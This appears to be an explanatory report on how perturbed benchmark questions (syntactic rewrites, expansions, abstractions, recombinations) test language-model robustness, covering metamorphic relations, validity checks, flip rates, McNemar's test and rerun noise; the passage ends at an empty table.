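# Text perturbations for testing the robustness of language models: syntactic rewriting, expansion and abstraction, and data recombination

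## What a text perturbation is and what it tests

A text perturbation is a controlled change to an input text, together with a prediction of whether and how the correct output should change. Researchers use perturbations mostly to test language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to continue or answer whatever text a user supplies. The standard measure of such a model is the share of questions it answers correctly on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. A high score may mean that the model can solve problems of that kind, but it may also mean that its training text contained those questions, or that the right answers in that benchmark happen to go with certain phrasings. Changing a question in a known way and giving it to the model again is an easy way to start distinguishing these explanations, though the result is rarely conclusive.

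### Seeds, variants and expected relations

Call the original text the seed and the changed text the variant. Let x be the seed, T the change and f(x) the model's output for x. The tester then needs an expected relation R, the stated link between the correct output for the seed and the correct output for the variant. A model passes when the pair

f(x), f(T(x))

satisfies R. In an invariance test R is plain equality, f(T(x)) = f(x), because the change should make no difference to the answer. In an answer-changing test the correct answer has to move in a known way, so that f(T(x)) = g(f(x)) for some rule g that turns the old answer into the new one. Racharak, Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues (2025), in *Test It Before You Trust It*, define every relation in their testing framework by the formula with g. Equality is then just the case in which g does nothing.

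The tester has to decide on R before looking at the outputs. If deleting a sentence from a question changes the answer, the tester learns very little until they can say whether the answer should have changed.

R connects the two outputs to each other and connects neither of them to the truth. A model that gives the same wrong answer twice therefore passes an invariance test. A failure is more informative, since (if R is right) at least one of the two answers must be wrong. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, give an example from OpenAI's GPT-4. The task was to decide whether a hypothesis follows from a premise. GPT-4 first classified the pair as neutral, meaning that the premise leaves the matter open. When the researchers paraphrased the input, it answered that the hypothesis does follow. Anyone can see that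 something went wrong there without knowing which answer was the mistake. (It was the second: nothing in the premise showed that the man it described was performing, and he could have been playing at home.)

### Metamorphic testing

Comparing outputs with one another is a technique from software engineering called metamorphic testing. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) proposed it for programs whose output is hard to check. For example, suppose a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a large network returns a route of length 34. Checking directly that this is the shortest would take a second program that already solves the problem reliably. But the tester can run the same program with the start and destination swapped, and if the length changes, the program has a bug. Software testers call a means of knowing the right output an oracle, and the lack of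 one the oracle problem. They call R a metamorphic relation.

Both kinds of test already appear in that 1998 report, which applies them to systems of linear equations. Swapping two equations must leave the solution unchanged, and swapping two columns of coefficients must swap the two matching entries of the solution. One faulty program in the report solves a system of three equations correctly but finds no solution after two of the equations are swapped. Checking the original answer by substituting it into the equations would not have revealed the fault.

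Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, review 93 studies that combine metamorphic testing with language models. They define a metamorphic relation R in general form as a subset of Xⁿ × Yⁿ with n ≥ 2, where X is the set of possible inputs and Y the set of possible outputs. R can therefore link two or more inputs and their outputs. The tester starts with some of these inputs and constructs the rest from them, sometimes also using the outputs of the first inputs. The general form is useful when a variant has more than one seed, as in T(x₁, x₂).

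Chen and colleagues also note that the swapped-route test does not apply to a directed graph, such as a network with one-way streets. The relation is false there, so a violation is not evidence against the program. *Towards a Complete Metamorphic Testing Pipeline* (2023) lists as an open difficulty of the method that a violation may come from either a fault or an input to which the relation never applied. A run without violations also does not prove that a program is free of faults.

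A tester can state exactly when the relation holds for networks, but usually has no such theorem for ordinary sentences. Zheng and colleagues illustrate an invariance relation by changing "The movie is good" to "The movie is excellent" and requiring the same sentiment label. This works if the labels are positive, neutral and negative, but would fail if they were star ratings. Cho and colleagues checked 937 violations by hand and judged only about 60% of them to be real faults, which is why careful testers check their variants before counting failures.

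### CheckList

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) adapts these ideas to language with CheckList, a method and software tool that sorts tests into three kinds. The paper's results for Google's commercial sentiment analysis service, mostly from late 2019, show how each kind works.

A minimum functionality test is a set of simple labeled examples, similar to a unit test in software. The tool generates sentences such as "I didn't love the food" from a template with slots for a negation, a positive verb and a thing, and Google's service failed on 76.4% of them. An invariance test makes changes that should not affect the label. When the researchers replaced one place name with another in tweets to airlines, the service failed 20.8% of the tests. A directional expectation test makes a change that should move the output in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite one.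 The researchers added phrases such as "You are lame." to tweets and required that the predicted sentiment not become more positive by more than a small tolerance. The service failed 34.6% of these tests.

Those failure rates are now dated, but the classification is still in use. Only the invariance and directional tests are perturbation tests in the sense defined above, since a minimum functionality test has no seed. Ribeiro and colleagues credit metamorphic testing as the inspiration for both. Neither needs labels, so a tester can run them on any raw text. A directional test can be somewhat looser than an answer-changing test, since "not more positive" allows the output to stay the same. In other cases it specifies the new answer. For example, if two questions both ask for the population of England and the tester changes England to Turkey in one of them, they are no longer duplicates.

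### One question, changed four ways

The following arithmetic problem will serve as a running example:

"A clinic ordered 40 doses of vaccine on Monday and had used 12 of them by Friday. How many doses are left?"

The answer is 28. The table gives variants from three families of perturbation: syntactic rewriting, expansion and abstraction (one variant of each), and data recombination.

| Family | Variant | Correct answer | What varies | What stays fixed |
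|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic rewriting | "By Friday, 12 of the 40 doses of vaccine ordered by a clinic on Monday had been used. How many doses are left?" | 28 | Grammar and word order | Content words and stated facts |
| Expansion | "A clinic with 6 examination rooms ordered 40 doses of vaccine on Monday and had used 12 of them by Friday. How many doses are left?" | 28 | Amount of detail | Every original fact, and the question |
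| Abstraction | "A clinic ordered n doses of vaccine on Monday and had used m of them by Friday. How many doses are left?" | n − m | How general the problem is | The story and the subtraction |
| Data recombination | "A clinic ordered 40 doses of vaccine on Monday and had used 12 of them by Friday. Each remaining dose costs $3. What do the remaining doses cost in total?" | $84 | How many problems the input contains | The facts and the solution of each part |

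Syntactic rewriting changes a text's grammatical structure but keeps its content words and truth conditions (the circumstances in which the text would be true). The clinic's stock is the same whether the sentence is active or passive, so R is equality.

Expansion makes a text longer or more specific. R depends on what the tester adds. The six examination rooms are a distractor, added material with no bearing on the answer, so R is again equality. Adding "Four of the remaining doses expired" changes the answer to 24 if the question is about usable doses.

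Unlike expansion, abstraction makes a text shorter or more general. Here it replaces numbers with variables, so R now requires an expression that yields 28 when n is 40 and m is 12.

Data recombination builds a new input from two or more existing ones. Here, the pricing problem leaves out the number of doses, and the answer to the clinic question supplies it. The relation R is f(T(x₁, x₂)) = 3 × f(x₁), where x₁ is the clinic question and x₂ is the pricing problem. A model that answers 27 to the seed and $81 to the variant satisfies R but is wrong both times. Since the correct answers are known here, a tester can also check each output against them, and there is rarely a reason not to do so with benchmark questions.

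This report groups operations from separate lines of work into three families, but the grouping is not an established taxonomy. Some larger collections include operations from all three. Cho and colleagues searched 1,024 papers and drew 191 metamorphic relations for language tasks from 44 of them. These include switching between active and passive voice, adding irrelevant sentences, replacing an entity with a coarser-grained one, and combining two questions into one input. Their catalogue lists the relations by task (translation, sentiment analysis, question answering and so on), so relations that use the same operation appear far apart.

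### Other ways of sorting perturbations

Many toolkits sort perturbations by linguistic level: character, word or sentence. This is convenient for software developers, but one label can cover different kinds of edit. In *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems* (2026), a sentence-level change is back-translation, which means translating a text into another language and back to get a paraphrase. In PromptBench, a benchmark of hostile prompt changes that Racharak and colleagues describe, the sentence level includes changes such as adding irrelevant sentences. The highest level in the rewriting prompts of *When is Routing Meaningful?* (2026) alters sentence structure or grammar while keeping the core meaning. Applied to the clinic question, these would produce a paraphrase, an expansion and a syntactic rewriting, respectively. R depends on how an edit affects the answer,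 but the level only identifies where in the text the edit was made.

*NL-Augmenter* (Dhole, Gangal and colleagues, 2021) avoids this problem by recording a transformation's linguistic level separately from its effect on meaning. The collection has 117 transformations from many contributors, plus 23 filters that pick out subsets of a dataset. One tag gives the linguistic level, and another gives whether the transformation always preserves the meaning, possibly changes it, adds to it or removes from it. The transformations include syntactic paraphrasing, swapping nouns for more general or more specific ones, adding sentences and joining two random sentences. Contributors assigned the meaning tags by judgement. In tests on text classifiers, the 22 transformations tagged "highly meaning-preserving" hurt performance more on average than 20 that might change the meaning. If lower scores mainly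 reflected a changed question, one would expect the second group to hurt performance more.

*perturber* (Tran, 2026) describes a software catalogue of 68 perturbations in 11 families. Tran groups them by what they act on, such as characters, layout, padding at the edges of the text, or the structure of a data schema. The "paraphrasing" family includes syntactic paraphrasing and wordy expansion, along with changes of register and round-trip translation. Tran includes a perturbation only if it is a natural change that preserves meaning. This rule suits a library of invariance tests, but it doesn't clearly cover the variable version of the clinic question or the pricing version, whose answers are supposed to change.

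Hong, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating LLMs' Mathematical and Coding Competency through Ontology-Guided Interventions*, come closer to sorting perturbations by what happens to the problem. Their ontology has 44 categories under two headings. Structural perturbations change or probe the reasoning behind an answer, while representational ones keep the logic and change how the question or the answer is expressed. They made the 216 questions of GSMore from five seeds in GSM8K, a benchmark of school arithmetic problems, and the 219 questions of HumanEval-Core from five seeds in HumanEval, a programming benchmark.

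The clinic variants fall into four categories of this scheme. Reordering is "Change Sequence", a representational change. Adding the examination rooms is "Introduce Distraction", which counts as structural even though the answer stays at 28. The variables belong to "Variable Response" and the pricing question to "Further Question", under two different subheadings of logic alteration. GPT-4 solved all five arithmetic seeds and 74.2% of the GSMore questions. This gap is not purely a measure of fragility, because the average over 44 categories mixes rewordings with questions that are plainly harder or that ask for something else, such as a critique of a solution. Five seeds are also a very small sample.

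### Typos and formatting

Typos, odd capitals, extra spaces and layout changes are perturbations by the definition above. CheckList uses typos for invariance tests, and more than half of the perturber catalogue consists of edits to spelling, spacing, case, punctuation or layout. But these edits fall outside the three families, because a misspelt word or a line break does not change the intended grammar of the clinic question, add information to it or bring in material from another question. They test whether a model can handle noise in the written form. According to Tran, such edits affect a model because it processes text in chunks of characters called tokens, and a typo splits a common word into tokens that rarely occur together. This explanation is plausible, but the perturber paper does not test it.

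Pooling such edits with the rest would also make the results harder to interpret. When Dhole and colleagues tested a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, a character-level change cut performance by 31%, while thirty lexical changes cut it by 4.4% on average. The 31% figure comes from a single transformation, so the exact ratio means little. But if differences of roughly that size are common, an average over both kinds mostly reflects how many typos the tester included.

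The expected relation for a typo is nearly always "same answer", and this rarely needs much justification. Racharak and colleagues give "I'm so tired" becoming "I'm so tried" as an example of a harmless typo, and most readers will recover the intended word. But if a typo turns 40 doses into 400, readers have no way to recover the original number, and the correct answer becomes 388.

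## Checking a perturbed text and measuring its effect

Suppose a careless edit to the clinic question changes "had used 12 of them by Friday" to "had 12 of them left by Friday". The correct answer is now 12, but the answer key still has 28, so the tester will mark a correct response wrong. If 30 of 1,000 variants contain slips like this, a model that makes no mistakes will appear to lose 3 points of accuracy. Many reported effects are no larger than that. The tester therefore can't attribute a drop in score to the model without knowing that the variants are valid, i.e. that the expected relation R holds between each seed and its variant.

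### Checks on the variant

The most direct check is human review, but its value depends heavily on what the reviewers decide. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) examined word substitutions from two automatic methods intended to preserve meaning. People rated how much they agreed that the changes preserved meaning, on a scale from 1 to 5. The averages for the two methods were 3.28 and 2.70, below the minimum of 4 that the paper proposes.

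*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) used a stricter procedure to check rewrites of the safety policies that a language model applies when it judges whether another AI system acted safely. Three annotators compared each rewrite with its original on six points, including the strength of each obligation, the exceptions and the default rule. A rewrite passed only if all three found all six points unchanged, and 97% of the rewrites meant to be equivalent passed at the first attempt. A checklist like this helps reviewers catch the changes it lists, but they can easily miss others.

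Review can also remove a large share of the material. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote families of very simple questions, each with a seed and its variants. An earlier filter left 251 families whose seeds most people could solve. The researchers then audited these families and removed 115 because of ambiguous wording, wrong reference answers, grading problems or variants that had altered the task.

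Some reviewers deliberately apply a lower standard. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) counts a variant as valid if the correct answer is unchanged and the text still contains the information needed to reach it. Three experts labeled samples of the four riskiest kinds of edit (typos, deleted function words, merged words and split words). GPT-5 judged 2,400 instances and found only five failures, for example where an edit had broken up a phrase like "greater than". This gives a validity rate of 99.8%, but GPT-5 and the human annotators disagreed on 6% of the cases they both judged, so the rate is less certain than it looks. The lower standard also allows changes in tone and emphasis, which are harmless in a multiple-choice science question but would matter in sarcasm detection.

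A check that takes less work uses entailment. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. If the seed and the variant entail each other, they have the same truth conditions. Both directions are needed to establish this. "A clinic with 6 examination rooms ordered 40 doses" entails "A clinic ordered 40 doses", so checking only that the variant entails the seed would miss the added rooms. An expansion is supposed to add information, so its variant should entail the seed but not the reverse, and a two-way check would wrongly reject it. Questions are neither true nor false, so the tester has to compare the final question separately from the facts before it. A model usually does the checking, and any entailments it misjudges get through. GPT-4's inconsistent answers about the man who might have been playing at home were mistakes of this kind.

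Embedding similarity is cheaper still. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar content tend to get similar lists. The usual score for two lists u and v is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The similarity equals 1 when the lists point in the same direction. Romanou and colleagues found an average of 0.962 across their perturbations other than paraphrases. A score that high can rule out large changes of topic, but it can miss small edits that matter. Changing 12 to 21 in the clinic question changes the answer but leaves almost every word in place, so the similarity may well stay high. A high average can also hide a few bad pairs.

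Other filters only look at whether the variant is well-formed. One common measure is perplexity, which is low when a language model finds each token of a text predictable from the tokens before it. For a text of m tokens it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/m) Σₜ log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁))

Rejecting variants with high perplexity removes garbled text. It doesn't catch a fluent sentence that contains a wrong number, and it may remove valid sentences with unusual grammar.

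Automatic grammar checkers have the same two weaknesses. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), people substituted words in movie reviews by hand, and in 34.7% of cases a grammar checker found more errors afterwards. A filter that rejected every such increase would have discarded about a third of these human edits. People also make grammar mistakes in ordinary text, so a check should at least count the errors that the edit introduced. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) therefore counts introduced errors separately from the total.

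Finally, the tester can solve the variant without looking at the seed's answer. A short program can do this for arithmetic, but other items need people, who make mistakes. Kelly and colleagues had four people solve each of 315 seeds. A reviewer attributed 244 of the 248 wrong answers to the person rather than the question. A wrong human answer is therefore weak evidence that a variant is flawed. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* accounts for this by comparing people's accuracy on variants with their accuracy on the originals.

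Re-solving does not detect changes in meaning that leave the answer unchanged. It is riskier when the solver is a language model. In about 8% of the wrong answers that Kelly and colleagues analyzed, the model had solved a well-known puzzle or accepted a false premise instead of accounting for the detail that made the question different. A solver that does this would approve a variant whose answer had changed. If the tester discards every variant that the solver gets wrong and then tests a similar model, the discarded variants may include those that would expose the failures the test was meant to find.

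### Rewriting models change how certain a claim is

Testers often ask a language model to write the variants without changing the meaning. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies one way this goes wrong. In one example, a radiology report mentions a lung disease as a possible explanation for something on an X-ray, but a paraphrase by the model Qwen3 8B presents it as the explanation.

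Five models paraphrased 397 single-sentence scientific findings and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports. They also rewrote the findings in the style of *The New York Times* and simplified the X-ray sentences for patients. GPT-5.4 mini then compared each original with its rewrite, without being told which was which, and rated on a five-point scale which expressed the main finding with greater certainty. It judged each pair in both orders, and contradictory verdicts counted as a tie.

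To validate this judge, the researchers collected ratings of 240 pairs from 129 people. The raters agreed only weakly (Krippendorff's alpha was about 0.25, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement). The judge, GPT-5.4 mini, had a correlation of 0.47 with the consensus, compared with 0.34 for the average individual rater, so it is a reasonable substitute for a human rater.

The share of plain paraphrases that altered the certainty of a scientific finding ranged from 37.5% for GPT-5.4 nano to 64% for Llama 3.3 70B. For sentences from X-ray reports, the range was 24.3% to 38.3%. Asking for newspaper style raised the share for scientific findings to as much as 75.3%, though few testers would use that instruction for an invariance test. Most of the models raised certainty at least 1.5 times as often as they lowered it. Llama 3.3 was an exception: it showed no bias on scientific findings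 and lowered certainty more often than it raised it on X-ray reports.

Repeated paraphrasing can make this worse. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the X-ray sentences after one round and 40% after five. Larger models were not reliably better at paraphrasing these sentences. The rate of altered certainty was 27.4% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 29.1% for Haiku. Setting the sampling temperature to zero, so that the model always picks the most likely next token, increased distortion in all five models. Belem and colleagues also tried telling the models to preserve the meaning, invent nothing and keep the original certainty. Combining these instructions reduced the average distortion rate for scientific paraphrases from 50.6% to 40.1%. Increases and decreases in certainty were then about equally common, so the instructions mostly removed the bias and left much of the distortion.

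The count includes slight shifts, and the clinic question contains no hedge that a rewrite could drop, so we can't conclude that half of all model-written variants are invalid. But if the task is to check a claim against a source, changing "may cause" to "causes" can change the correct answer. A two-way entailment check should in principle catch this change, because "X may cause Y" does not entail "X causes Y". Embedding similarity and grammar filters would probably miss it.

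### Measuring the gap and the flips

Once the variants are valid, the tester can sort the results by whether the model was right on the seed and on the variant. Here is an invented result for 1,000 questions, with one variant each:

| | Variant right | Variant wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Seed right | a = 720 | b = 80 |
| Seed wrong | c = 50 | d = 150 |

Accuracy is 80% on the seeds and 77% on the variants. With N for the number of questions, the accuracy gap is

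(b − c) / N = (80 − 50) / 1,000 = 3 points

The flip rate is the share of items on which the model's correctness changes. Here it is 13%, with 8% of items changing from right to wrong (b/N) and 5% from wrong to right (c/N). Some researchers instead divide each count by the number of items that could have flipped in that direction, which gives a right-to-wrong rate of b/(a + b) = 10% and a wrong-to-right rate of c/(c + d) = 25%. All of these are legitimate, but a reader cannot interpret "a flip rate of 10%" without knowing the direction and the denominator.

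In *Fragile Reasoning*, Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) tested three small open models on 677 pairs of GSM8K problems. Each pair matched an original problem with a variant that either replaced the characters' names or changed the format of the numbers, such as "$5" to "5 dollars". The reported flip rates are 45.1% for Mistral-7B, 33.5% for Llama-3-8B and 28.8% for Qwen2.5-7B. These rates count only right-to-wrong flips and divide by all pairs, so Mistral's figure is 305 of 677. Because they leave out wrong-to-right flips, they aren't enough to calculate the accuracy gap between the originals and the variants.

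In every model, changing the number format produced a higher flip rate than changing the names. For Mistral, the rates were 63.1% for number format and 27.3% for names. Mistral must therefore have solved at least 63.1% of the seeds in the number-format pairs and at most 36.9% of the variants, a large drop for such a small edit.

Han and colleagues also looked for the cause of the flips inside the models. For 60 flipped items per model, they copied internal activations from the successful run on the seed into the failed run on the variant, one layer at a time. This restored the right answer for 43 items in Llama-3, 3 in Mistral and none in Qwen. Similar flip rates can therefore come from different internal failures. Even in Llama-3, the most successful repair fixed only 12.2% of the flipped items.

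If an item has more than two possible answers, a tester can also count every change of answer, including changes from one wrong answer to another, which don't affect accuracy. In *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1 Nano each changed about 19.5% of their answers under one kind of perturbation. Accuracy fell by 6 points for Qwen and 8 for GPT-4.1 Nano. According to the paper, Qwen switched between wrong answers more often.

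With several variants per item, a stricter measure is the share of items on which the model gets every variant right. Let yᵢⱼ be 1 if the model answers variant j of item i correctly and 0 otherwise. With k variants, accuracy on all variants is

(1/N) Σᵢ (yᵢ₁ × yᵢ₂ × … × yᵢₖ)

The share of items on which a model answers every variant correctly can only stay level or fall as the tester adds variants. If a model had a 97% chance of answering each variant correctly and its errors were independent, it would get every variant right on about 89% of items with four variants per item and about 74% with ten. Scores that use different numbers of variants are therefore not comparable.

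### McNemar's test

Is a gap of 3 points more than luck? The 870 questions on which nothing changed (720 right both times and 150 wrong both times) have no bearing on this. If the perturbation makes no difference on average, each of the remaining 130 questions is as likely to have flipped in one direction as in the other. The number of right-to-wrong flips, b, then behaves like the number of heads in n = b + c tosses of a fair coin, which has mean n/2 and variance n/4. The distance from the mean in standard deviations is

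z = (b − n/2) / √(n/4) = (b − c) / √(b + c)

Squaring this gives McNemar's statistic:

(b − c)² / (b + c) = (80 − 50)² / (80 + 50) = 900 / 130 ≈ 6.9

Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time and a value of 6.9 or more just under 1% of the time, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. When few questions flip, calculating the coin-toss probability exactly is better.

The same 3-point gap could be much stronger or weaker evidence, depending on how many answers flip in each direction. The statistic would be 30 with 30 flips from right to wrong and none back, but only 1.6 with 300 flips from right to wrong and 270 back. A tester who treated 80% and 77% as scores on two unrelated sets of questions would get z ≈ 1.6 and conclude that the difference might well be chance. The test also assumes that the items are independent, so five variants of each of 200 seeds can't be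 counted as 1,000 separate questions.

### Checking the scoring

Even with valid variants and the right formula, a tester can mismeasure robustness by scoring the answers badly. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 differently worded prompt templates. One common scoring method takes the option to which the model assigns the highest probability as its answer. Under this method, Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template. When a second language model instead compared Gemma-2's written answers with the correct ones, the standard deviation of accuracy across templates fell from 28 points to 0.5. For the four open models, the average correlation between model rankings under different templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

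Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity is largely an artifact of scoring, which seems too strong. Their evidence does show that scoring can create a lot of apparent sensitivity. But when human annotators marked 600 answers per benchmark, only 73% of the questions got the same verdict under all 12 templates. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, 52% did. Accuracy can hold steady while many individual answers change between right and wrong, if the gains and losses roughly cancel.

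The number-format result in *Fragile Reasoning* is a good candidate for this check. A question containing "5 dollars" may lead a model to write "28 dollars" instead of "28", and a strict comparison could mark that as wrong. Reading a few dozen of the flipped answers would show whether this happened.

### Separating rewording from sampling noise

Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. If a model has probability p of answering an item correctly, exactly one of two runs of the same prompt will be correct with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 18% for p = 0.9. A tester who runs the seed and the variant once each would see that flip rate even if the rewording had no effect.

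This noise adds equally to b and c on average, so it does not bias the accuracy gap, but it makes a real gap harder to detect. It also inflates the flip rate, which can be corrected for by running the unchanged prompt again and measuring how often the answer changes anyway.

*Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) shows why a perturbation's effect needs to be compared with the change on a plain rerun. The study varied the labeled examples in the prompt and also reran the original prompt on all 198 items for four models. With new examples, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3-VL-235B changed about 7% of their answers, which was 3.4 to 4.5 times their change on a plain rerun. GPT-5.5 changed 11.4% and GPT-5.4 changed 14.4%, but this was only 1.2 to 1.3 times their change on a rerun. Without the reruns, the OpenAI models would have seemed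 about twice as sensitive to the examples as the other two.

Weng and colleagues build the correction into their measure:

excess flip rate = flip rate after rewriting − flip rate on an identical rerun

Setting the temperature to zero does not replace rerunning the unchanged prompts. In one study that ran each unchanged prompt three times at a temperature of zero, GPT-5.4 mini disagreed with itself on 6.8% of pairs of runs. Its verdicts flipped 7% to 9% of the time after a rewrite, so without the reruns it would have looked like the least stable of the four main models. Across the rewrites that people had certified as equivalent, its flip rate exceeded this rerun rate by 1.1 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. For Claude Haiku 4.5 the rerun rate was 0.7% and the excess was 3.6 points, and for Gemini 3 Flash they were 1.1% and 7.6 points.

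More reruns also increase the power to detect small effects. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates prediction noise, which comes from a model giving different answers to the same question, from data noise, which comes from the sampling of questions. Averaging over repeated runs reduces prediction noise but not data noise. Wang finds that prediction noise is typically larger than data noise when two models are compared on the same questions. On HumanEval's 164 programming questions, two models must differ by about 11 points for statistical significance if the analysis ignores the pairing and uses one run per model. Pairing reduces this to about 8 points, and averaging over runs as well reduces it to between 2 and 4. A perturbation test is already paired, so averaging over reruns is the main remaining improvement.

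### Comparing average answers

Some tasks have no right answer against which to check the model's output. For example, if a model rates the quality of an argument between 0 and 1, the tester can only compare its average ratings of the original and the rewrite. Let X and Y be the ratings from single runs on the two versions, with means μ_X and μ_Y and variances σ_X² and σ_Y². The tester wants to estimate (μ_X − μ_Y)².

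The obvious estimate is to run each version n times and square the difference between the sample means, X̄ and Ȳ. But this is too large on average. For any random quantity Z, the mean of Z² is the square of Z's mean plus its variance. Setting Z = X̄ − Ȳ, and using the fact that averaging n independent runs divides the variance by n, gives

E[(X̄ − Ȳ)²] = (μ_X − μ_Y)² + (σ_X² + σ_Y²)/n

The last term is pure sampling noise. Suppose that the rewording has no effect and ratings have a standard deviation of 0.2. With five runs per version, the naive estimate averages 0.016, which looks like a difference of about 0.13 in the ratings. The researcher Caspar Oesterheld therefore subtracts an estimate of the noise:

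D = (X̄ − Ȳ)² − (s_X² + s_Y²)/n

Here s_X² and s_Y² are the usual sample variances, which divide by n − 1 and so require at least two runs. They are correct on average, so D is too. D can be negative for a single pair even though the true value cannot. The tester should keep negative values when averaging, because replacing them with zero would bring the bias back.

A model that gives every argument the same rating would get a perfect score on this measure. Oesterheld corrects for this by dividing the measure by the variance of the model's ratings across the whole dataset. This correction is sensible but imperfect, since a model can increase that variance by giving extreme ratings, without rating equivalent texts more consistently.

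Oesterheld used the measure to test whether more consistent models are also better at philosophy and similar subjects, where reliable answer keys are scarce. The test used a dataset of critiques that already had a measure of how well a model ranks them. Oesterheld had models reword critiques, approved 398 rewrites by hand, and sampled 20 to 40 ratings per wording. Across 32 models, inconsistency and ranking error had a correlation of 0.38 (p = 0.03), so models that ranked critiques better tended to be more consistent. This result excludes one extremely inconsistent model. Including it lowers the correlation to 0.19 (p = 0.30) but barely changes the rank correlation, which goes from 0.36 to 0.35.

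Another experiment kept the model fixed and varied the prompt and temperature at random. The correlation was 0.24 (p = 0.0095) across 116 settings of GPT-5 Nano and 0.03 (p = 0.78) across 105 settings of Claude 3 Haiku. Oesterheld could not collect more data on Claude 3 Haiku because Anthropic had retired it. Consistency and competence are probably related, but only weakly. GPT-4.1 Nano, for example, was among the most consistent models but not among the best judges. These results also do not show that training a model to be consistent would make it more competent.

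### Brittlebench

Romanou and colleagues apply many perturbations to standard benchmarks and measure how much of the variation in a model's results comes from the wording. Let Y be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, D the item and P the perturbation. The variance of Y then splits into two parts:

Var(Y) = Var_D(E_P[Y | D]) + E_D[Var_P(Y | D)]

The first term is large when some items are consistently easy for the model and others are consistently hard. The second is the average variance within an item. An item's variance is zero if the model gets it right under every perturbation or wrong under every one, and 0.25 if the model gets it right half the time. To compute a model's brittleness score, each term is summed over the benchmarks, and the second sum is divided by the total of the two.

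The share was roughly half for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. But Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt only once, so the second term includes sampling noise as well as the effect of wording, which is why they call the result an upper bound. GPT-5.4 mini's verdicts often changed on identical prompts in the study by Weng and colleagues, so the true share could be noticeably lower for some models.

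The October 2026 version of the paper reports a largest average drop of about 21%. This matches the result for Llama 3.1 8B, whose average accuracy on six multiple-choice benchmarks fell from 43.5% to 21.9% when the researchers put quotation marks at both ends of prompts that contained no solved examples. When the prompts included a few solved examples, the same edit lowered Qwen3 8B's accuracy by 27 points.

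These are extreme cases, and the edits that caused them fall outside the three families. In the test without solved examples, typos and other word-level edits lowered every model's score by 6 to 10 points in the worst case. Paraphrases in the same test, including purely syntactic ones, lowered most models' scores by about a point or less and slightly raised the scores of two of the Llama models. The exception was GPT-5, which lost about 5 points but ran with minimal reasoning.

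Perturbations can also change how models rank against each other. A single perturbation changed the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. That figure counts any change of order, even two nearly tied models trading places, so the correlation between the old and new rankings is a better measure of how much the order changed. Swapping two neighbors in a list of six lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.94. In Brittlebench, the average correlation without solved examples ranged from 0.91 for extra spaces around punctuation to 0.63 for added line breaks. So some perturbations only reorder models with similar scores, while line breaks and quotation marks can reorder much of the list.

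### Humanity's First Exam

Kelly and colleagues combine accuracy on all variants and repeated runs into one score. Their benchmark has 136 families of four questions, each made up of a seed and three close variants, and more than half of the families involve images. One example is counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising. Variants rename things, reorder clauses or alter the layout. They may change the correct answer but should keep the same task and difficulty.

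Each of 18 models answered every question six times. If c of the six answers are correct, the chance that four of them picked at random are all correct is

pass^4 = C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four answers from c. A model that is right five times out of six has a single-try accuracy of 83% but a pass^4 of only 5/15, or 33%. The score for a family multiplies the pass^4 values of its four questions, and so estimates the chance of 16 correct answers in a row.

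The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on single tries, but their family scores averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Much of this drop comes from requiring 16 successes, which magnifies a small error rate. Carbon's average pass^4 on individual questions was 93.8%. If its failures within a family were unrelated, its expected family score would be 0.938⁴, or 77.4%. Its actual score of 80.5% was only slightly higher, so failing one question was a weak sign that Carbon would fail others in the same family.

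Repeated runs show where the failures come from. Averaged over the models, about half of the shortfall in family scores came from questions that a model got wrong in all six runs, which sampling noise can hardly explain. The rest came from questions that a model got wrong in only some runs.

The error rates don't apply to simple questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept a variant only if at least one of seven earlier models had failed it. In one family of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. The models got it wrong in 78 of 108 attempts, against 11 failures on the other three questions combined. The variant had passed the manual audit, so it may contain something that is difficult for models in general. But it could also be harder for people than its seed, which nobody has measured because the human solvers answered only the seeds.

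## How syntactic rewriting works

Syntactic rewriting must keep the content words, which are the nouns, main verbs, adjectives, adverbs and numbers. The tester may add, drop or change function words such as "by", "was" and "that", and may inflect a content word differently, so "orders" can become "ordered by". Replacing "ordered" with "bought" makes the result a paraphrase rather than a syntactic rewrite, and replacing it with "will order" changes the facts.

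A syntactic rewrite must preserve a sentence's truth conditions as well as its content words. "The doctor called the nurse" has the same content words as "The nurse called the doctor" but describes a different event.

### The operations

| Operation | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
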